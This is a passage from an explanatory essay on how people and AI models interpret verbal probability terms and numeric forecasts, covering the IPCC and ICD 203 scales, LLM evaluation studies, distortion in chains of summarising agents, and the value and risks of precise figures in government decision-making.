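This effect is probably smaller than the differences between people. Mosteller and Youtz described the effects of context as mild. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which each person's reading of a word stayed fairly stable across sentences from a climate report, while readings varied widely between people. This was a weak test of context, however, because every sentence was about the climate. Base rates could affect readings more in a brief that covers both a coup and a budget vote. Even in the climate sentences, people read "likely" as significantly higher for a vaguely defined event (the "most extreme" hot and cold nights) than for a precise one (a 4-metre rise in sea level).

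People also tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Bonnefon (2006) attributes this to politeness, since people use phrases like "it is possible" to soften bad news as well as to express doubt. A minister who reads that her policy has "possibly" failed may suspect tact and raise the figure. But readers can also err in the other direction. Budescu and colleagues cite work by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently depending on severity, and who speculated that the public underestimates the probabilities in climate reports as a result. A minister who has worked with an analyst for years knows whether to expect tact or alarm from him, but she has less to go on with a chatbot, whose manner may change with the next version.

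### Testing the climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has used a standard scale of probability words for two decades. "Exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%, "very unlikely" below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%.

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand it. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values consistent with the sentence. One group had no guidance. Another could open the official scale at any time. The rest saw a numeric range beside the probability word in each sentence,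 either the official range or a narrower one.

When the text gave no figures, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 67% for "likely". "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" both had a median of 33%, so adding "very" did not change the median. The results may exaggerate how badly readers understood the negative terms, because three of the six sentences that used them had a second negation, as in a claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number.

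Access to the official scale helped only a little. Of the readers who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. A glossary at the back of an AI-written brief would probably do no better, since a busy minister is less likely to look up a term than a volunteer in an experiment about what such terms mean.

Putting numerical ranges beside the words helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. The median estimates became 90% for "very likely", 70% for "likely", 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The median for "very unlikely" was still well above the 10% ceiling, even though the sentence now gave the range.

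The same team then ran a much larger study, using eight sentences and more than 11,000 volunteers across 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority read "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves as above 90%, and the vast majority put it around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms and brought readers in different countries closer together. The pull towards 50% therefore extends beyond Illinois students and English, and it probably affects readers of translated briefs too.

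### Building a scale from readers' own usage

The IPCC asks readers to learn the meanings it assigns to probability words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) instead derived numerical ranges for these words from what readers already take them to mean.

They started with about 350 Americans from the large climate survey, who had each given a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound for four probability words shown without a sentence around them. They turned each person's three figures for a word into a "membership function", a curve that shows how well each probability fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the best estimate, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the upper bound. For example, if someone answers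 50, 70 and 80% for "likely", 70% scores 1, 60% and 75% both score 0.5, and 45% scores 0.

The researchers averaged these curves across participants and placed the boundary between neighbouring words where their average curves crossed. This put the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" at 75%. A simpler method used only the best estimates and put the boundary where the distributions for the two words crossed, at 65%.

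Ho and colleagues then tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers of the climate sentences. Between 40 and 50% of their best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about a quarter inside the official ones, even though the readers could look up the official scale and had never seen the new one.

Part of the gain comes from wider bands. The official "very likely" spans 10 percentage points and the new one 25, so more answers fall inside it by chance alone. But a panel that is 95% sure of something can't say so with a word that also covers 76%. More than half of the estimates still fall outside the new bands, and no set of boundaries will make readers agree when their usage differs this much.

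The same method worked better with intelligence analysts. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, fitted each of eight phrases. They then checked the resulting scale against the judgments of 27 British analysts. These are some of the ranges, next to the official ones; the last two columns come from membership functions:

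| Word | IPCC | ICD 203 | UK Defence Intelligence, as of 2015 | US public | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 80 to 95% | 75 to 85% | 75 to 100% | 80 to 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 55 to 80% | 55 to 70% | 40 to 75% | 50 to 80% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 20 to 45% | 15 to 20% | 15 to 40% | 20 to 40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 5 to 20% | below 10% | 0 to 15% | 10 to 20% |

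An American analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would not. The British scale had gaps, so it had no word for a 72% chance. An AI system trained on thousands of documents that use these different scales has no single official meaning to learn. If a brief calls both a climate risk and a military risk "likely", the word may mean something different in each case.

On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fell inside the ranges built from the Canadians' usage, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British one. For most phrases, though, their judgments were closer to the US scale than to the British one. For "probably", 84% of their judgments fell inside the US range and only 24% inside the British one.

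The US scale scored lower mostly because of its extreme terms. None of the British analysts' judgments of "remote chance" fell between 1 and 5%, and only 12% of those of "almost certain" fell between 95 and 99%. These results may reflect the questionnaire more than the analysts' usage. Ho and colleagues describe the British task as similar to the Canadian one, which offered only multiples of 10. On such a form, a judgment could fall between 95 and 99% only if the analyst rated 90% and 100% equally well and the researchers averaged the two. Without the two extreme phrases, the US scale scored 81%, slightly above the 79% for the scale built from usage. ICD 203 therefore already fits what analysts mean in the middle of the range, and an AI system that writes for them has little reason to use anything else there. Its extreme terms are more doubtful, because the Canadian analysts barely distinguished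 "very likely" from "almost certain".

### Hidden advice

Readers may act differently on two phrases even when a scale assigns them the same figure, because the phrases can differ in directionality. For example, "a small probability" draws attention to the chance that an event will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't.

Two phrases can lead people to give very different advice even when they convey about the same probability. In an experiment published in 1999, the Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked participants to advise a friend who was considering a costly treatment for migraine. About nine in ten recommended the treatment when doctors saw "some possibility" that it would help. Only about a third did when the doctors called its helping "quite uncertain", although people put both phrases at roughly 30%.

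Suppose an AI system gives the ceasefire a 30% chance of collapsing. It could defensibly write either that there is "some possibility" of a collapse or that a collapse is "unlikely". A minister who reads "some possibility" will want to know what would happen to the depot, but if she reads "unlikely" she will probably move on. By choosing the phrase, the system in effect advises her, even though it has not been told that the decision threshold is 35% and may not have been told about the depot.

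Negative words can also change how readers judge the evidence. Marie Juanchich and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025 that readers perceive less agreement among scientists when a forecast calls an outcome "unlikely" than when it gives the outcome "a small probability". Perhaps "unlikely" sounds like a reply to someone who has claimed the opposite. The minister could conclude from the word that the analysts are divided when they all agree on 20%, again confusing credence with the strength of the evidence.

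Standard scales make this hard to avoid. Every ICD 203 term for a probability below 45%, such as "unlikely", "improbable" or "remote", points towards the event not happening. A system that follows the directive must therefore call a 40% chance of war "unlikely", even though most governments would start preparing at well below 40%. It could instead write that peace is "likely", but this directs attention away from war just as much. Kent noticed the problem in a footnote, and it remains in the modern scale.

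### How AI models read the words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4, with 123 people who had answered an online survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider. They put each of 17 probability expressions into short sentences and asked the models for a number. For example, one prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable it was that they would launch before us.

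GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the human answers on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The number is 13 in the version published in *npj Complexity*, according to Ballon in *When “Probably” Isn't Enough*, a news article from the researchers' university. The largest gaps were in the middle of the scale. GPT-4's median for "likely" was about four fifths, 15 points above the human median of about two thirds. The gap was 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". GPT-4's answers matched the human ones on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

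Kejriwal (2026) suggests in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that people rely on context and experience to interpret probability words, while a model may average over conflicting uses in its training data. This is a guess, and it doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5's answers were closer to people's than those of the more capable GPT-4.

The language of the prompt also mattered. With Chinese prompts, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" moved by 40. The second shift may be a translation problem, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies a high probability instead of a low one. Problems of this kind are a risk for a foreign ministry that uses AI systems to summarise documents in other languages.

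Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 turns numbers into words. They gave it a sample of 20 measurements, such as people's heights, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in some interval. In one example, 12 of the 20 were below the cutoff, so the chance was about 60%, and the model had to choose from phrases ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than chance on all four measures of consistency. One of these checks that the phrase never weakens as the interval widens, and the model scored nearly perfectly on it, largely by giving the same phrase every time. A reader who sees "likely" week after week from such a model will assume that the probability hasn't changed, when it may have.

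Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, several of them much newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 expressions without any surrounding sentence and asked for a number from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people do.

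"Possible" was again the worst case. The models averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and disagreed with each other more than on any other word. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation, most models gave more consistent answers across repeated attempts, but several leading ones became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because explaining the word brought out both readings. Asking for explanations also caused some strange failures. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

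The models also treated opposite words as more symmetrical than people do. Their figures for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the models overrate negative words in particular, but the evidence is thin. The extra gap for negative words was about 2 points with the plain prompt, which was borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant when the models also explained their answers.

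### Why the two studies sound different

Tang and colleagues concluded that models and people diverge on most expressions, while Petridis and colleagues concluded that models follow people closely. Newer models may explain some of this difference, but the prompts probably explain more. "With what probability do you think they will launch before us?" asks for the model's own opinion about the event, so its answer depends on its beliefs about launches as well as on the meaning of "probably". *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, examined this problem. As Petridis and colleagues summarise the result, models assign the same expression a higher probability when they believe the statement it is attached to, and the effect is much larger in models than in people. Such beliefs have less influence when the prompt gives the word without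 a statement.

The two studies also took their human figures from different sources. Tang and colleagues used one online survey of 123 people, and Petridis and colleagues used averages from studies carried out before 1990. Some of the gap that Petridis and colleagues found could therefore come from changes in human usage since then, though Mosteller and Youtz found that usage was stable, which makes a large change unlikely.

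The findings are compatible, because a model that places every word 10 points too high still ranks the words correctly but fails a test of whether its figures match people's. Both studies found such a shift for "likely", and in the newer one the shift was statistically significant across the 19 models for both positive and negative words. The size of the shift matters more to a minister than the order of the words, because her threshold is a number.

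The direction of the shift also depends on who is writing. If a model uses "likely" for 80% and people use it for 65%, a minister reading the model's report will take the probability to be lower than the model's estimate, while a model reading an analyst's report will take it to be higher than the analyst's. This assumes that a model attaches the same probability to a word when writing as when reading, which Petridis and colleagues tested.

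### From number to word and back

They drew 30 numbers at random between 0 and 100. For each, they asked a model for a word or short phrase that described the probability, and then, in a separate query, what number that phrase represented. They did this five times per number, and the score was the average distance between the original number and the model's answer.

Putting numbers into words inevitably loses some precision, because there are fewer phrases than numbers. If a model uses *k* evenly spaced phrases, each covers a band 100/*k* points wide. On average, a number lies a quarter of the band's width from its middle, so even a perfectly consistent model is off by an average of 25/*k* points. With 15 phrases, that is 1.7 points. A model that always returns 50 is off by an average of 25 points.

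| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

GPT-5.5, using its own choice of phrases, had an error of 4.5 points, about as small as that of an analyst and reader who both follow the official ICD 203 scale perfectly. The same arithmetic gives them an error of about 4.7 points if credences are spread evenly over the scale and the reader always takes the middle of the band. The smallest models are useless for this task. GPT-5.4 nano did worse than always answering 50, and the researchers could not distinguish Mistral 7B's answers from chance.

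Some models were also inconsistent in their word choice. GPT-5.4 picked nearly the same phrase every time it was given the same number, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 used about three different phrases in five attempts. An official comparing this week's brief with last week's could mistake a change in wording for a change in the estimated probability.

### When one AI system summarises another

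A brief may pass through one AI system that makes the forecast, another that merges it with other material, and a third that shortens the result to a page. Petridis and colleagues sent each phrase back to the model that had chosen it, so the errors they measured don't include disagreement between models or effects of the surrounding text. In a real chain of systems, both would add to these errors.

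Suppose a human analyst gives the ceasefire a 62% chance of holding and writes "likely", which is correct under ICD 203. The chance of a collapse is 38%, above the 35% threshold, so the depot should move. A summarising agent takes "likely" as 80%, as GPT-4 did. It has to use ICD 203, where exactly 80% counts as both "likely" and "very likely", and it chooses "very likely". The minister takes this as about 85%, in line with Mosteller and Youtz's rule. She therefore puts the chance of a collapse at 15% and leaves the depot where it is. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the forecast has moved 23 points without any new evidence.

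The drift can also go the other way. A forecasting system that gives the ceasefire an 80% chance of holding may write "likely", which the minister takes to mean 65%. She then puts the chance of a collapse at 35%, right at the threshold, when the system's estimate was 20%.

Even a logically equivalent paraphrase can change the probability that readers infer. An agent told to write positively might change "unlikely to collapse" to "likely to hold". For the average person in the 1990 benchmark, "unlikely" means about 15% and "likely" about 70%, so the rewrite doubles the apparent chance of a collapse from 15% to 30%. For the models, the chances implied by the two phrases differ by only about 4 percentage points, so a second model checking the paraphrase for accuracy would find little to correct.

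The summarising agent's own beliefs can also affect how it reports a forecast. If the agent expects the ceasefire to fail, the effect that Belém and colleagues studied would lead it to read "likely to hold" as a lower probability than the forecaster meant. If it then rewords the forecast, the reader gets a blend of the two views presented as the forecaster's own. The blend could be more accurate, but nobody could score it, because neither the forecaster nor the agent made that forecast.

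In a hypothetical everyday example from Ballon, a doctor notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", by which she means 1 or 2%, and an AI assistant turns this into an email that mentions a "meaningful risk". Officials often ask for this kind of rewriting. The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship also had AI turn the findings into a standard report.

Larger models should lose less at each step, but developers often use small, cheap ones for summarising, and these did worst in the test. A better safeguard than using a larger model is to keep the original figure attached to the claim and have every later agent copy it. Kejriwal proposes that systems ask what a person means by a vague word, or at least say how they are interpreting it. Asking is practical when an analyst types a note into a chatbot, but in an automatic chain there may be nobody to ask, so the figure has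 to accompany the word from the start.

### What words do well

Ho and colleagues note that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural, and that numbers risk false precision. They also mention a less respectable motive for avoiding numbers, which is that numbers make errors easier to expose. This gives a ministry a reason to insist on numbers from both people and AI systems.

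A vague word can be an honest way to report disagreement, because it can cover several views where a single figure would represent only one. Budescu and colleagues point out that the IPCC chose words partly because its authors disagreed. But in 1951 "serious possibility" also covered everyone's view, from 20 to 80%, and nobody noticed the disagreement. Using a vague word is honest only when the reader's uncertainty about its meaning roughly matches the writers' uncertainty about the event. Budescu and colleagues doubt that this held for the IPCC, because a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean below 70%, and they find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors had anything that low in mind.

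Numbers are also ambiguous. Ho and colleagues observe that a reader can take a single number to mean "about", "exactly", "at least" or "at most" that much. These misreadings are probably smaller than the gap between 55 and 90% for "likely".

The best argument for words follows from Teigen's work on directionality. A writer can use a probability word to show whether a chance is worth attention, which a bare figure can't do. A minister who reads that a neighbouring government has a 5% chance of falling this month may not know if that is high or low. If an experienced analyst writes that there is "a real chance" of it, she learns that he thinks she should prepare. His judgment draws on what he knows about how often governments like this one fall and how a collapse would affect her.

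An AI system may have neither piece of information, and its choice between "a real chance" and "unlikely" may reflect only which phrase is common in similar texts. If it has information about the stakes, it can explain why the probability matters, for example by writing that the chance is 5%, that this is five times the usual monthly rate, and that the embassy should check its evacuation plan. The minister can then reject the advice but still use the figure.

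## What precise numbers add to a decision, and how they can mislead

The 5% helps the minister because she can compare it with her decision threshold. Suppose that acting costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Her expected loss without action is *pL*, so acting is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*. Her threshold for *p* is therefore *C*/*L*.

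The relief depot had a threshold of 35%, because moving it cost £3.5 million and losing it would cost £10 million. If a haulier now offers to move it for £3 million, the threshold falls to 30%. The brief calls a collapse of the ceasefire "unlikely", which means 20 to 45% in ICD 203. That word could properly describe a 22% chance or a 41% chance, so the minister needs the number to decide whether to move the depot. At 22%, leaving the depot where it is has an expected loss of £2.2 million, so moving it would waste £0.8 million. At 41%, the expected loss is £4.1 million, so moving it would save £1.1 million.

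To put a price on the missing figure, suppose the writer's credences, when he writes "unlikely", are spread evenly between 20 and 45%. A minister who sees only the word does best to move the depot every time, because the middle of the band, 32.5%, is above her threshold. In the 40% of cases where the credence is below 30%, this is a mistake that wastes £0.5 million on average, so the figure is worth £0.2 million per brief to her. If moving the depot cost £6 million, the threshold would be 60%, far outside the band, and the figure would be worth nothing. The figure is useful to a reader when her threshold falls inside the band that the word covers. A writer with several readers seldom knows all their thresholds, which is a good reason to give the figure anyway.

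The rule simplifies by assuming that moving the depot saves everything in it, and that the minister minds a £10 million loss ten times as much as a £1 million one. If the move saved only three quarters of the value, she would divide by £7.5 million and get a threshold of 40%. A forecast of 41% would then barely justify moving, and an error of two points could reverse the decision.

In 1961 John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and topple Fidel Castro. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds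 were favourable. He might still have gone ahead if they had given him the figure, but he would have known that they thought the plan would probably fail.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

A figure is useful only if the forecaster can tell 22% from 41%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the research project that first identified superforecasters. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions from a US government tournament held from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

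The volunteers had all given percentages. The researchers sorted these into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. They tried the seven bands of ICD 203, seven equal bands from another US intelligence guide, three bands for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two bands for phrases like "we assess", which convey only that something is more likely than not. Their unit of analysis was the question, so that one person's many updates on the same question didn't count as separate evidence. The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets:

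| Rounded into | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded (original score) | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| ICD 203 bands | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236% (54.7%) |
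| Two bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562% (142%) |

Rounding forecasts to the ICD 203 bands reduces accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters. Coarser bands reduce it much more, and the best forecasters lose the most under every system. Some of the superforecasters' percentage losses look large because their original error scores were so low that a small increase is a large share of them.

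The method also favors words because it assigns every reader the exact midpoint of the band, while real readers put "likely" anywhere from 55 to 90%. The table therefore shows what a ministry would lose if everyone knew the scale and followed it.

A calibrated forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* but reports a rounded figure *p* scores (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² otherwise. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², so rounding adds (*p* − *q*)². If she believes 22% and the reader gets 32.5%, the middle of "unlikely", rounding adds 0.105², or 0.011. This raises her expected score from 0.172 to 0.183, which is about 6% worse. If credences are spread evenly over a band, rounding them to the middle adds an average of the band's width squared divided by 12, or 0.005 for a band 25 points wide.

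The same error matters more near the ends of the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 1% chance. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding turns her 1% into 7%. This adds only 0.004 to her expected score, but that score was 0.010, so it gets 38% worse. ICD 203 has a narrow band at each end and turns her 1% into 3%, which makes her score only 4% worse. This is why superforecasters' scores worsened much less under ICD 203 than under the equal bands, where they worsened by an average of 86% in the two end bands but only 2% around even chances.

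Less skilled forecasters were often overconfident at the extremes, so rounding their estimates there typically helped slightly. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That matters to anyone watching for coups or mass killings, because the difference between a 1% and a 7% risk may determine which countries get attention.

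The study did not randomly assign volunteers to use words or numbers, its forecasts were made an average of only 76 days ahead, and all its questions had outcomes clear enough to score. Forecasters may be able to draw fewer distinctions between probabilities when a minister asks about a rival's intentions in five years' time.

### How fine an AI system's figures should be

Friedman, Baker and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bands to which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters the average was 11.3, so each band covered about 9 percentage points. Their regressions imply three or four bands for an average forecaster outside that group. Some of this gap arises because superforecasters answered more questions, and small losses are easier to detect in a longer record. The number of bands was about 0.65 higher for forecasters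 whom the project had randomly assigned to an hour of training than for the rest, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

An AI system that matches superforecasters is therefore accurate enough to justify reporting probabilities in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale, and in finer steps near 0 and 100%. GPT-6 Astra's score of about 0.17 in the test by Wang and colleagues falls between those of the untrained individuals and the trained teams in the table. The questions were different, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that converting such a system's forecasts to ICD 203 bands would worsen its score by around 1%, provided that readers took each band to mean its midpoint.

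For a system like Claude Opus 5.5, improving calibration matters more than removing digits. Its forecasts in the same test differed from observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. An error of that size adds 0.012 to the expected Brier score, while rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest 10% adds 0.0008 on average, less than a tenth as much.

The ministry can check this on its own archive by rounding past forecasts to steps of 5, 10 and 20 points and rescoring them. If forecasts rounded to steps of 10 score no worse than the originals, the system has shown no skill at finer distinctions. Printing "73%" would then not reduce accuracy, and the case against it would depend on how readers interpret the extra digit.

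### What people mean by false precision

In a study by Barnes, which Dhami (2018) summarises in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Canadian intelligence analysts gave several reasons for avoiding numbers. They found it hard to calculate a figure for something they could in principle know but didn't. They also worried that managers would use the figures to evaluate them, and that numbers would give readers a false sense of precision.

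The last worry combines three complaints. A number may be more precise than the forecaster's skill justifies. Readers may take that precision as a sign of good evidence. And a weak argument may prevail because it includes a figure.

The standard textbook on intelligence raises the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. For tournament forecasters the difference was real, but they had practice and feedback, which most officials lack. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 probability judgments made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time,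 and even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

Officials did little better with words, so these results are not a strong case against letting them use numbers. Friedman had some officials answer with a standard list of probability words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The surveys were quick, so the results describe first impressions rather than finished analysis. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit found them underconfident.

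Some evidence suggests that numbers make overconfidence worse. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) randomly assigned officials to estimate probabilities with percentages or with seven probability words. After the researchers converted both sets of answers to a common scale, Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages. With other ways of converting the words, the gap was 6 to 11%. People who used percentages chose the extremes more often, and this accounted for the whole gap. One explanation the researchers offer is that a person who is nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 90 or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers values as low as 80%. Among the better half of forecasters, the format made no significant difference.

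An official's estimate can also depend on which of two opposite outcomes the question asks about. Friedman asked half the officials for the chance that one group had killed more civilians than another, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110%. An analyst can run the same check on an AI system by asking, in separate conversations, for the chance that the ceasefire holds and the chance that it collapses. If the answers are 75% and 35%, scaling them to add up to 100% gives a 32% chance of collapse, which is close to a 30% threshold.

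### Digits as a sign of good evidence

Readers seem to treat extra digits as a sign of confidence. In one experiment, 187 undergraduates judged how sure other people were of their answers to ten questions. They rated people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" as more confident than those who gave answers like "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed prices in a game and chose which audience members would advise them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that they clearly preferred those who had said "$63" to those who had said "$60".

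Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested whether people also follow precise advice more closely. In their experiment with 195 people, participants gave somewhat more weight to more precise advice, and their view of its quality accounted for the effect. The researchers had considered that very precise advice might backfire by seeming absurd, but they found no sign of this.

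All of these experiments used quantities such as distances and prices, so applying their results to probabilities is an extrapolation, though 73% may well look better founded than 70%. The effect could also be weaker for AI systems. When a person says "2,611", the listener wonders why they chose to be exact, but most people know that computers print digits by default. This difference is less clear with chatbots because they write like people.

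*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* describes experiments in which people who tend to think things over rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also appear more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next. An AI system that gives 55% to one event and 90% to another may therefore deservedly earn more respect than one that gives 95% to both.

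Giving a number doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more believable. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reviews experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which people rated the credibility of forecasters who used words, point numbers or ranges. The format made no significant difference before people knew how the forecasts had turned out. Collins and Mandel doubt that participants had much to base their ratings on at that stage, so this is weak evidence that the formats are equally credible.

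Most of these comparisons don't show whether numbers or precision are to blame. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, point out that researchers usually compare a vague word with an exact percentage, but numbers can be vague too, as in "around 20%". In their experiments on which format speakers choose, one of the main differences between situations shrank greatly when they held precision constant. Readers who distrust "73%" might therefore accept "around 70%".

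### Officials deciding on words and figures

Recommendations to use force often come without a figure for the chance of success. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite General Stanley McChrystal, who in 2009 asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best option may still have too small a chance of success to be worth pursuing. But many officials fear that putting a number on such judgments would create an illusion of rigour and encourage leaders to act on thin evidence.

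Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 208 officials at the US National War College and 1,458 members of the public. Each read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. The researchers randomly showed participants the probabilities as either words or percentages, and also varied whether the probabilities were favourable, neutral or unfavourable. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information. A second group of 199 officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

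Percentages did not raise support for acting or reduce the wish to wait, the two effects they should have if numbers create an illusion of rigour. Among the War College officials, average support was 0.10 points lower with percentages than with words, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. It was 0.45 points lower among the public and 0.81 points lower in the second group of officials (4.52 compared with 5.33). Officials in that group were also more willing to wait with percentages (4.11) than with words (3.14). Percentages did not raise support for good prospects, and among the public they lowered support more for neutral prospects (0.75 points) than for bad ones (0.39 points). Readers were therefore not simply giving the percentages more weight, which would have made good prospects look better and bad ones worse.

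The numbers may have made officials more cautious because they implied a riskier mission than the words did, rather than because they prompted more careful thought. In the neutral hostage scenario, harm to civilians was "unlikely" in the word version and had a 35% chance in the number version, but people usually read "unlikely" as about 15%. The chance that the hostages were at the site was "likely" or 65%, and the chance of then getting them out alive was "very likely" or 80%. Multiplying the percentages gives a 52% chance of success. People usually read the two phrases as 70% and 85%, which gives about 60%. So the officials who saw words probably believed they were considering a safer mission. The researchers call for more work on why the numbers reduced support.

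Both versions also included a warning that the judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Percentages didn't make officials reckless when they came with that warning. The experiment doesn't show how a chatbot's "65%" would affect officials without it.

### Figures that win arguments

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised what he calls incredible certitude, the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his main examples in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how each bill would affect the federal budget. In 2010 the office predicted that President Obama's health care law would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal part of the law would reduce them by $337 billion. The 2017 report included a written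 warning that the estimates were uncertain, but no measure of how uncertain. Both parties in Congress use these figures, and the press mostly repeats them as facts.

Analysts have an incentive to give a single number. Manski recalls a fellow economist telling him that a client can't be given bounds and needs a point. A former director of the budget office expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty. Manski finds little evidence for the defence that the public can't cope with uncertainty, since people differ widely in how they handle it. He answers the defence that one agreed figure makes decisions simpler by saying that a simple decision based on a wrong figure may be a worse one. He wants the office to publish a low and a high estimate, although ranges can also mislead. In Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance*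 (2026), he makes the same complaint about both camps in the climate debate.

This criticism applies only partly to probabilities. "$337 billion" gives no sign of uncertainty, while readers can see from "70%" that the forecast will often be wrong. But a probability can still rest on a hidden assumption. An AI system might give the ceasefire a 70% chance because it has assumed that a foreign power will keep paying the militias. If those payments are in doubt, the minister should see the assumption, and ideally a second probability for the case where they stop. Manski documents how agencies report figures but doesn't measure how those figures affect votes, so his examples can't show how often a number has undue influence on a decision.

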